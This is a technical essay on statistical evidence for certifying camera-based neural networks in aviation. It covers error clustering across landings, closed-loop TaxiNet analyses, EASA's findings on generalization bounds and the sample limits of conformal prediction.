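Suppose a network guides an aircraft through the last minute before touchdown, processing ten images a second, or 600 in total. Undetected wrong guidance would be catastrophic, so the limit on its probability is 10⁻⁹, counted per landing because the function matters only on landing. Let p be the probability that the network is dangerously wrong on any one image.

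If a single wrong image is fatal and the errors are independent, the probability of an accident during a landing of 600 images is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, or about 600p, where p is the probability of an error on one image. To keep the probability of an accident at or below 10⁻⁹ per landing, p can be no more than about 1.7 × 10⁻¹². If the network is instead wrong on either all 600 images or none, the probability of an accident is p, which can then be as high as 10⁻⁹.

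Both results follow from one formula. Whatever the pattern of errors, a landing contains 600p wrong images on average. If the landings with any errors contain c of them on average, then

P(at least one wrong image in a landing) = 600p / c.

With rare independent errors c is almost exactly 1, and with errors that fill the landing it is 600.

With a filter that, like Daedalean's tracker, ignores isolated errors, the system would fail only after, say, five wrong images in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of failure is then about 600p⁵, which stays below 10⁻⁹ if the network is wrong on no more than one image in about 230. If errors instead persist throughout the landing, the filter doesn't help, and the allowed error rate per image is still 10⁻⁹. Clustering therefore makes the requirement about four million times stricter when there is a filter, whereas it made it 600 times looser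 without one.

Bursts of exactly five errors do more damage than errors that fill a whole landing, because each burst contains only as many errors as it takes to defeat the filter.

| What causes the accident | Errors independent | Errors in bursts of five | Errors fill the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong image | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |
| Five wrong images in a row | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |

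Each entry is the highest tolerable error rate per image. A developer who knows nothing about how errors cluster can safely use only the smallest entry in each row.

Even moderate clustering of errors invalidates the most generous entry. If a network is wrong on 0.44 per cent of images, and a wrong image is followed by another wrong one half the time, the chance of five wrong images in a row during a landing is about 600 × 0.0044 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or one in twelve.

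### How long errors last

Aviation already makes this kind of conversion for satellite navigation. A receiver on the aircraft compares satellite signals with one another and raises an alarm if they disagree, and a false alarm can interrupt an approach. An example in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) allows the vertical part of the calculation to cause four false alarms per million 15-second periods. With one position per second, the simplest method divides that figure by 15 and allows 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ false alarms per position.

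But satellite errors typically change slowly, over about 100 seconds, so engineers commonly treated the 15 seconds as a single sample and allowed the full 4 × 10⁻⁶ per position. Dunik and Orejas of Honeywell instead calculated the chance of a false alarm at each moment, given that none had occurred before. They found that the correct allowance was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the usual figure.

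They could do this because they had a standard mathematical description of how the error drifts. No such description exists for camera networks in general. The three-second correlation in Daedalean's landing network would make a one-minute landing equivalent to about 20 independent samples. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 20 gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per image, but this is the same shortcut, and it applies only when a single wrong image is fatal.

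Research on self-driving cars also points to the duration of errors as the important quantity. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the share of time detection worked. A car that often missed the vehicle ahead could still avoid it if each gap was short. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, proposes a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probabilities of errors in single frames. The expression can vary with conditions, because they affect how errors depend on each other.

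*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that only 19.9 per cent of severe perception errors could lead to a vehicle failure, because the others happen when the traffic poses no danger. For an aircraft on the ground, the equivalent question is how the error affects its path.

### A probabilistic model of taxiing

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway, has become a standard case for closed-loop analysis. As with ACAS Xu, analysts have to study the network together with the aircraft's motion, because each wrong turn changes the next image.

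Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error frequencies. They divided position on the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and heading into three (left, straight and right). They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it picked each band. It picked the correct position band 62 per cent of the time and the correct heading band 70 per cent of the time. The heading frequencies were as follows.

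| Actual heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The model then repeats a cycle:

1. The aircraft is in one of the 15 combinations of position and heading.
2. The model draws an estimate at random, using the frequencies for that combination.
3. The controller chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right.
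4. The aircraft moves to a new combination, or fails by going more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state. The program PRISM takes a fraction of a second to add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and pointing straight, the published frequencies give a probability of about 0.9 per cent of leaving the taxiway within three moves, and about 1.7 per cent of turning too far. These probabilities are very high by certification standards, but they are much smaller than the network's error rates because the aircraft often corrects a wrong turn at the next step.

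Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check based on the network's internal values. The check rejects 18 per cent of images, and after each rejection the system takes another picture, up to ten times, before it gives up. Over the same three moves, the check roughly halves both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. The model probably underestimates the chance of giving up. It treats rejections as independent, so ten in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But ten pictures from nearly the same spot show nearly the same scene, and whatever caused the first rejection will probably cause the next.

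The measured frequencies are uncertain, so the team used another program to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, at levels from 95 to 99 per cent. Within two hours, the program could calculate intervals for no more than three moves, and only because the team left out every error that had not occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway led to an estimate on the right. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that the error happens less than about 0.75 per cent of the time. Including the unobserved errors in a shorter calculation changed the interval very little. That is reassuring when the failure probability is around 1 per cent, but whether a system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ could depend entirely on errors that nobody has yet observed.

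The analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time and that each test image is drawn from it independently. In the model, one wrong estimate makes another more likely only if it has moved the aircraft to a position where wrong estimates are more common. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

### When the light does not change

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet picked the right heading band for 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. The team built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft at least 90 per cent likely to start centred and straight.

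| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at every step | Redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the earlier model's assumption that the light can change from day to dusk and back between one image and the next. The resulting figure doesn't describe any real taxi run, since it is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the figure for a dark one.

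It is about right as an average over all runs, though. The accuracy figures imply that about 57 per cent of the images were dark. If that share of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright, about 33 per cent of all runs would fail. Conditions that last a whole run hardly change the average here because failures are so common.

When failures are rare and a filter has to catch them, averaging the network's error rate over different conditions can greatly understate how often the system fails. Suppose again that a landing has 600 images and the filter fails after five errors in a row. The network is wrong on 0.1 per cent of images in clear air and 4 per cent in haze, and one landing in ten is hazy. The overall error rate is 0.49 per cent. If haze came and went at random between images, the system would fail on about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ of landings, which is close to the target. But haze lasts for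 the whole landing, so the system fails on about 6 × 10⁻⁶ of landings, more than 3,000 times as many, even though the errors within each landing are independent.

The figure for hazy landings alone is 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the FAA assigned haze a probability of 1, as it does for other weather that aircraft are designed to handle, the manufacturer could not reduce the figure tenfold on the grounds that haze is uncommon.

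Watson and colleagues also show how a steady rate can come out of such a model. If the aircraft ends each stretch of 20 steps in a position that meets the same conditions as its starting position, and the risk in each stretch is at most ε, then the risk over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light they proved this with ε at 1 per cent, so the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the lowest ε they report is 30.6 per cent, which raises the limit for ten stretches to 97 per cent. They warn against taking the numbers literally because the model is coarse. But the formula gives an hourly rate a clear meaning, provided an error in one stretch does not leave the aircraft worse off in the next.

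### Searching for the likeliest failure

The Markov models depend on error frequencies that developers measured on ordinary images. Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of disturbances that would make a system fail, favouring the more likely ones. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied it to a network much like the one in the GE study. The network in the 2020 paper steered a simulated Cessna at 5 metres per second using one image per second.

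In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre away. The team then let a learning program disturb each picture and rewarded it for driving the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline with the most likely disturbances it could find. Because searching all possible changes to 128 pixels would have been impractical, the program chose only the strength of the disturbance, and a verification tool worked out which change of that strength would move the steering most.

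The search found no failure with changes of up to 2.7 per cent of the full brightness range per pixel. At 2.8 per cent it steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 4 per cent in 11. At 3.5 per cent, pushing constantly in one direction did not cause a failure, but the program learned to turn the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the researchers instead tried 5,000 random disturbances per picture at the same strength, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

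These failures come from many modest steering errors in a row, so a count of only the large errors on single images might miss all of them. Conversely, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) traced the aircraft's path and found that some large TaxiNet errors did not cause a failure.

The search also found that the aircraft reached the taxiway's edge when it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere. Because the gaps are fixed, the next aircraft to cross there would face the same difficulty.

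Julian and colleagues rate each sequence by multiplying the likelihoods of its disturbances, which assumes the disturbances are independent. This ranks failures but does not give their probability, and it can badly underestimate the probability of a disturbance that lasts. If a smear on the lens has a probability of one in a thousand, treating a smear that stays for eleven pictures as eleven independent smears gives a probability of 10⁻³³ instead of one in a thousand.

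### Closed-loop methods that assume less

Some newer methods avoid the independence assumption by allowing for the worst possible sequence of errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this to a taxiing aircraft. The analyst chooses limits that cover a certain share of the network's measured errors, assumes the most harmful error within those limits at every moment, and calculates the positions from which the aircraft could still leave the taxiway. Under one controller that responded strongly to the heading estimate, the aircraft drifted off course while the estimates showed it aligned. The result holds however the errors are related, as long as they stay within the limits. But 600 images will contain a few errors beyond limits that cover 99 per cent, and for those the original problem returns.

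*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a second network, as earlier researchers had done, but gives that network inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. The verifier lets these conditions take any value in their range at every step, so a proof holds whether the light stays constant or varies within that range. The taxiing version of the network, with 50,000 parameters, reproduced unseen frames more accurately than an older generator with 2.76 million.

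Akinwande and colleagues ran the proofs on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. Of 10,000 combinations of starting distance and speed, they proved 4,677 safe for the colour-camera version and found failures in 3,498. The rest were undecided after 550 hours on a graphics processor. Many of the failures were unavoidable because the car started too close to stop. The result is a map of safe starting points without probabilities. The researchers have no formal guarantee that the generator matches a real camera.

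*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives each error frequency a range instead of a single value and calculates the highest failure probability that the ranges allow. It then uses data from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the new frequencies fall within the ranges. The result combines a confidence level with a safety probability, for instance 95 per cent confidence that the system is safe on at least 99 per cent of runs in the new environment. The method was tested on two simulated tasks, neither involving an aircraft. It addresses the assumption that the mix of images never changes, but it still draws the surroundings independently at each step, so lasting haze would need separate treatment.

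### Measurements that would settle the question

A test set of separate images cannot show how errors follow one another. Developers would have to record complete landings, label every image, count the errors in each landing, and measure how long each run of errors lasted. They would also have to fly repeatedly to the same runways in similar light to find out how often an error recurs in the same place.

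The unit of evidence would then be the landing, or even the combination of runway and weather. Paul and colleagues' 26,396 test images for the GE network would make up 44 landings of 600 images each. If all 44 went perfectly, the result would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 7 per cent per landing.

A modest test campaign could still show that a conversion is wrong. If a network is wrong on 0.44 per cent of images and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing five wrong images in a row during a thousand landings is about one in a million. One such run would be enough to reject the independence assumption and the failure rate that depends on it. If no run appeared, the developer could claim only that the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent per landing, a bound three million times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

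## What generalization bounds can support

A thousand landings without a failure support the claim that a network fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of landings, including future ones. A theorem called a generalization bound has to justify the step from recorded landings to future ones. It gives an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data developers used to assess it.

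EASA asks developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" when they plan the training and to check those bounds on test data afterwards. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, links this demand to the guidance for CS 25.1309, under which manufacturers must make conservative assumptions where a safety assessment is uncertain. An error rate measured on a sample can be too low by chance, and a bound adds a margin for that. For now EASA limits unsupervised learning to level D, partly because developers would find it harder to supply bounds for it.

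### The terms of a bound

EASA writes a bound in the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

G is the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average error in operation and its average error during development. ε is the largest gap the developers allow for, such as 0.01. δ is the probability that the gap exceeds ε because the data happened to be unrepresentative.

The probability P is taken over the random collection of the data. If a hundred teams each gathered their own images and computed a 95 per cent bound, the gap would exceed ε for at most about five of them, and no team could tell whether it was one of those five. δ is therefore not the chance of an error on a flight. Dependent images or distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee.

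### A finished network and held-out images

The simplest bound applies to a frozen network that developers test on n images they kept out of training. Each image counts as 1 if the network is dangerously wrong and as 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, then gives

P(true error rate ≥ measured rate + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, n is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ images. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year and recording ten images a second, would need about 14 million years to collect them, even if every image were independent.

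The zero-failure rule requires far fewer images for the same target.

| Margin, or highest error rate | Images needed under Hoeffding's inequality | Images needed if the network gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 15,000 | 300 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 billion | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, so it has to cover a network that is wrong half the time, whose measured rate varies most from one sample to the next. The measured rate varies much less when errors are rare, and a calculation that takes this into account needs less data. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 100,000 images, or 0.05 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.44 per cent on the true error rate, and an exact calculation gives 0.063 per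 cent. The figure of 10¹⁸ is therefore a poor argument against certification, because the figure a manufacturer would have to deal with is three billion.

Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in ten million multiplies the number of images required by only 5.4, whereas making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred.

The MLEAP team considered a bound of this kind and calculated that a gap of 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence would require 265 million test examples. (A footnote in their report gives almost 50,000 for a gap of 10⁻² at 90 per cent confidence, but their formula gives about 15,000.) They concluded that the bound required too much data and turned to bounds that developers can calculate from the training process.

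### Choosing among many networks

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network that developers chose before they looked at the test images. If they compare M candidates on the same images and keep the best, that network's result may be partly luck, so they need to replace 1/δ in the formula with M/δ. With 10,000 held-out images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single network and 2.2 for the best of a thousand.

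EASA recommends something similar as an interim solution. It refers developers to a bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues that does not depend on the size of the network but requires a large test set in addition to the training data. The MLEAP team dismissed a version of this bound as useless in practice because they counted every network that fits the design constraints as a candidate, which makes the set of candidates practically infinite. That seems too strict. As the MLEAP team states the theorem, developers only have to fix the set without using the held-out data. For example, if developers list a thousand candidates before looking at the held-out images, the set contains only those thousand.

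However, training selects one network from a vast number, which makes bounds computed from training data much harder to obtain.

### Why counting weights fails

The classical approach measures how flexible a family of networks is by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. EASA gives the bound as

G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

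where d is the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. To bring the gap below one percentage point, n has to be about 124,000 times d. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. A camera network with a million weights would then need more than 100 billion training images, compared with 15,000 held-out images for the same margin.

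The requirement is so extreme because the bound has to hold for every network in the family, including those that only memorise their training data. Experiments that the MLEAP team reviewed show that large networks can learn images with randomly assigned labels. Such a network makes no errors on its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. A bound that covers both this network and a useful one of the same size has to allow for the worse of the two. A tighter bound requires some information about which network the training found.

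### Bounds for a cloud of networks

PAC-Bayes bounds use that information. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The method works with a cloud of networks whose weights differ slightly, and goes roughly like this:

1. Before looking at the data, the developers fix a starting cloud, called the prior.
2. They train, and describe the result as another cloud around the trained weights, called the posterior.
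3. They draw networks from the trained cloud and average their errors on the training data.
4. They add a penalty that grows with the distance between the two clouds.

In a version by McAllester that the MLEAP team used, the result is

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of that distance. With 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, a KL of 5,000 adds about 20 percentage points to the training error, and a KL of 100 adds 3.4. Even a KL of zero, which would mean that training had changed nothing, adds 1.8. The number of weights does not appear, so a very large network can have a useful bound if training did not have to move the cloud far.

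Dziugaite and Roy applied PAC-Bayes bounds to networks with far more weights than training examples. Starting from the weights found by ordinary training, they minimised the bound itself to find a large surrounding region in which the average error stayed low. Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that they replaced the count of errors with a smooth upper limit to make the search easier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they obtained bounds between 0.16 and 0.22. Alquier calls these the first bounds for deep networks that were not vacuous, meaning that they ruled something out.

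These bounds are still weak for engineering use. Networks of this kind normally misread only a few per cent of the digits, so the bound allows several times the actual error rate. A test on 10,000 held-out digits would have supported a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The theorem also limits only the average error across the cloud of networks, while an aircraft would carry one frozen network, which could be worse than the average.

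*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still counts the PAC-Bayesian method among the most promising for deep networks. Developers can shorten the distance between the starting and trained distributions over network weights by using part of their data to choose the starting distribution and calculating the bound on the rest. The more data they use for that choice, the less the remaining training moves the distribution and the more the procedure resembles an ordinary held-out test.

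### Bounds from compression

Compression bounds reduce the number of candidates instead. If a developer can describe a network in b bits, using a format chosen before seeing the data, there are at most 2ᵇ networks to allow for, and the margin is

√[(0.69b + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

With 60,000 examples, a margin of ten percentage points requires a description of at most about 1,700 bits, or just over 200 bytes. A network with 425,000 weights stored at 32 bits each takes up 13.6 million bits. With a billion independent examples, the description could be up to 36 kilobytes long for a margin of one point.

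A compression bound strictly covers only the compressed network. This is a drawback for researchers, who want to explain why the original works, but it could be an advantage in aviation, since onboard computers often need a compressed version anyway. However, the compression would have to be far more severe than rounding the weights to fewer digits.

### What the MLEAP study found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP study from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They reviewed thirteen bounds and tried many of them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of clothing in ten classes. They measured error by cross-entropy, which is 0 when the network is perfectly confident in the correct answer and about 2.3 when it gives all ten classes equal probability. Across six network designs, the gap between training and test error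 was at most 0.4, while the bounds they calculated after training ranged from 1.2 to 147.

They then redesigned one network to make its bounds smaller, reducing it to about 425,000 weights. One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, although the measured gap was only 0.05. By the team's calculation, this guarantees that the network gives the correct class an average probability of about 37 per cent. But the redesigned network's accuracy on the test images was 89 per cent, down from 91. If the team had not used the test images to choose the design, those images alone would support an error rate below about 12 per cent, which is much more informative. Another bound fell to 0.54, but the theorem behind it assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

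The team also calculated four bounds for each of three aviation uses. The table gives the lowest and highest values after training.

| Use | Weights | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control radio | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The bounds for the two large networks are useless, and the team estimated that useful ones would take more than a billion training examples. The bounds for ACAS Xu are tight, because the network is small and the table it learns from is huge. But they limit the average error in the scores, and the scores of two advisories can differ by only 1 per cent, so an error of a few tenths of a per cent can change the advice. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found came from networks of this type.

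The bounds are also an unreliable guide to design. On Fashion-MNIST, most of them favoured networks with fewer weights, but the MLEAP team's tuning of the fully connected networks favoured an eleven-layer design. The report describes an experiment by other researchers on more than 10,000 networks, in which some complexity measures tended to rise as generalization improved. When the MLEAP team enlarged the training set with rotated and shifted copies of its pictures, test error fell until the set reached 100,000 pictures, then rose as it grew towards a million. Entering a million as n in any of these formulas would have made the bound smaller even though the test error had risen.

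In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that generalization bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. Bounds, at least those computed from training data, therefore cannot support a failure-probability target for camera networks. The report's recommendation is to add evidence such as statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors. EASA had already written in its Concept Paper that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

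### Averages and particular conditions

Even with a larger data set, a bound on average error may allow a very high error rate in one condition. The MLEAP team acknowledges that a network with guaranteed average performance can still perform poorly in some regions of its operating domain. If a condition accounts for a share s of the images, and the error rate over all images is at most B, the error rate within the condition can be as high as B/s. For example, if B is one in a thousand and patches of snow lie beside the runway in one image in a thousand, the network could be wrong on every one of those images without violating the bound.

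Safety assessors need the error rate within each condition, which developers can obtain by testing each condition separately. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions into 1,000 cells. To claim an error rate below 1 per cent in every cell, with 95 per cent confidence across all the cells, a team would need to test about 990 independent images per cell without an error, or roughly a million in total. That is affordable, but about 300 of the cells contained no images, so a bound of this kind supports no claim about them. Developers also cannot separately test a condition that nobody has thought of.

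### How far a modest bound can go

Supporters of bounds can reply that many functions do not need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and that a bound of 10⁻² or 10⁻³ is useful for less critical functions or for a network with a monitor. Galibert and colleagues similarly suggest that system-level monitoring could handle a model's acceptable weaknesses.

The reply is convincing for minor failure conditions, where the tolerable rate is 10⁻³ per hour. If a function gives one recommendation per flight hour, such as a cruising altitude, 3,000 independent trials without an error would support that rate. However, the bound has to apply to each use. If each landing involves 600 images, a bound of 10⁻³ per image would permit an error on up to 60 per cent of landings.

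The target for major failure conditions is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A network with a bound of 10⁻³ could meet it if a monitor missed no more than one in a hundred of the network's dangerous errors. If each claim had 95 per cent confidence, both would hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. This is achievable and falls within EASA's current limit of level C. But naturally occurring errors would take too long to collect here as well, so the separate bound on the network saves effort only if developers can produce realistic errors faster than they occur in service.

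For a hazardous condition, the same monitor could miss at most one error in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, developers would need about 30,000 errors, which would take about 30 million uses of a network that errs once in a thousand uses.

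## What conformal prediction can support

A generalization bound limits how often a network is wrong over many images, but it does not help a pilot or a monitor judge the current image. Conformal prediction adds a margin to each output. For the runway's left edge, the system gives a range of positions instead of a single one, and a theorem guarantees that such ranges contain the true position at a rate the developers choose. Developers can add the method to a trained network without retraining it.

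### From past errors to a margin

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code. It needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. Suppose a team has 19 calibration images and accepts an error rate a of 10 per cent:

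1. The team gives each calibration image a score for how wrong the network was. Here the score is the error in pixels, and the 19 scores in order are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 21.
2. It takes as its threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images. Here that is position 18, and the threshold is 12.
3. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the network puts the edge at pixel 200, the set runs from 188 to 212.

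The method works because the error on the new image is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 12 only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent. In general,

1 − a ≤ P(the set contains the truth) ≤ 1 − a + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The lower limit holds for any network, however poor, but a poor network gets sets too wide to use.

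The ranking argument assumes that the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 images is equally likely.

### The averages behind the guarantee

The 10 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. A team that happens to collect easy images gets a threshold that is too low. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage that a given calibration set achieves varies around 1 − a with a variance of a(1 − a)/(n + 2). With 19 images, the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and about one team in twelve would get prediction sets that contain the truth less than 80 per cent of the time. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is just under one point.

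Like a generalization bound, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the error rate in one condition, such as haze, can be much higher than the guaranteed rate. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a guarantee for each individual input as "generally impossible to achieve". Developers can calibrate separately for haze and for clear air, but each condition then needs its own calibration set.

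### The sample limit

If the team in the example wanted an error rate of 1 per cent, the threshold would be the score in position 20 × 0.99, which rounds up to 20, and the list has only 19 scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible answer. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that such a set satisfies the guarantee but has "no practical utility". For an informative set, the position can be no higher than n:

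(n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, so n ≥ 1/a − 1.

Conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration examples to support an error rate of 1 per cent, and at least 999,999,999 to support 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 examples, the lowest error rate it can support is 1 in 1,001.

At that limit, the threshold is the largest error in the whole calibration set. If the set includes one image on which the network mistook a river for a runway, as Daedalean's prototype briefly did in cruise, the margin for every later image must be wide enough to cover that mistake. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, which matters more here. A team with a billion examples would have a 37 per cent chance that its actual error rate was above 10⁻⁹. It would need three billion to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the same number as under the zero-failure rule, because no calibration error exceeds the threshold and calibration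 therefore amounts to a test without failures.

### Experiments on runway images

Public images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft were scarce until *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a data set of them. Most of the images were made with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The 14,433 training images show 32 runways at 16 airports. Of the 2,315 test images, only 103 are real, taken from landing videos and labelled by hand. The main task assumes clear daylight and a runway in full view.

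In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used LARD to test conformal prediction on two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw a box around the runway. As in Daedalean's landing system, the later stages use only the image inside the box, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can spoil the position estimate. On the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true boxes, the detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3, because the detectors found nearly all the runways but almost always cut a little off them.

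Zouzou and colleagues scored each side of the box by how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one. They accepted an error rate of 30 per cent for the whole box and divided it equally, allowing 7.5 per cent for each side. In one version they moved every side outwards by a fixed number of pixels, and in the other by a proportion of the box's size.

| Detector and type of margin | Boxes that contain the whole runway | Average margin per side, in pixels | Average growth in box size |
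|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 | 16% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 | 13% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 | 13% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 | 11% |

All four versions beat the 70 per cent target, and the added margins are small compared with the boxes, which average about 190 to 200 pixels across. This is a real improvement for little effort, but an error rate of 30 per cent is far from any certification target. Splitting the error rate a among four sides also raises the minimum number of calibration images to 4/a − 1. Even if all 2,315 test images had been used for calibration, the method could not have guaranteed an error rate below about one in 580. The coverage figures also count only the boxes that the detector drew, so they leave out any runway it missed altogether.

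### What a change of conditions costs

The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images, and it can fail when they don't. The zero-failure rule and the generalization bounds depend on a similar assumption, so distribution shift can undermine all three.

In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured the damage from a shift between simulated and real images on a task that resembles runway guidance. Their network locates eleven points on a satellite in an image, and conformal prediction puts a disk around each. The final set contains every position and orientation of the satellite that places all the points inside their disks. The researchers calibrated on computer-generated images and tested on photographs of a mock-up in soft light and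 in harsh direct light. They then repeated the calibration after a second network altered the computer-generated images to look like the photographs. This left the satellite's outline unchanged, so the labels stayed correct.

| Intended coverage | Soft light, original calibration | Direct light, original calibration | Soft light, altered images | Direct light, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
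| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

Some of the misses could be detected because no position fitted all eleven disks, which left the set empty. In the others, the set looked normal but excluded the true position. With the original calibration, these undetected misses affected up to 43.5 per cent of the photographs. With the altered images, they affected at most 3.3 per cent, but the disks were much larger. In two example pictures at the 90 per cent level, the typical radius grew from about 11 pixels to roughly 100.

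Chenni and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the altered images. The second network was trained on unlabelled photographs taken in the same light as the test photographs, which they describe as a favourable setting. The silent failures could return in lighting that the unlabelled photographs did not include.

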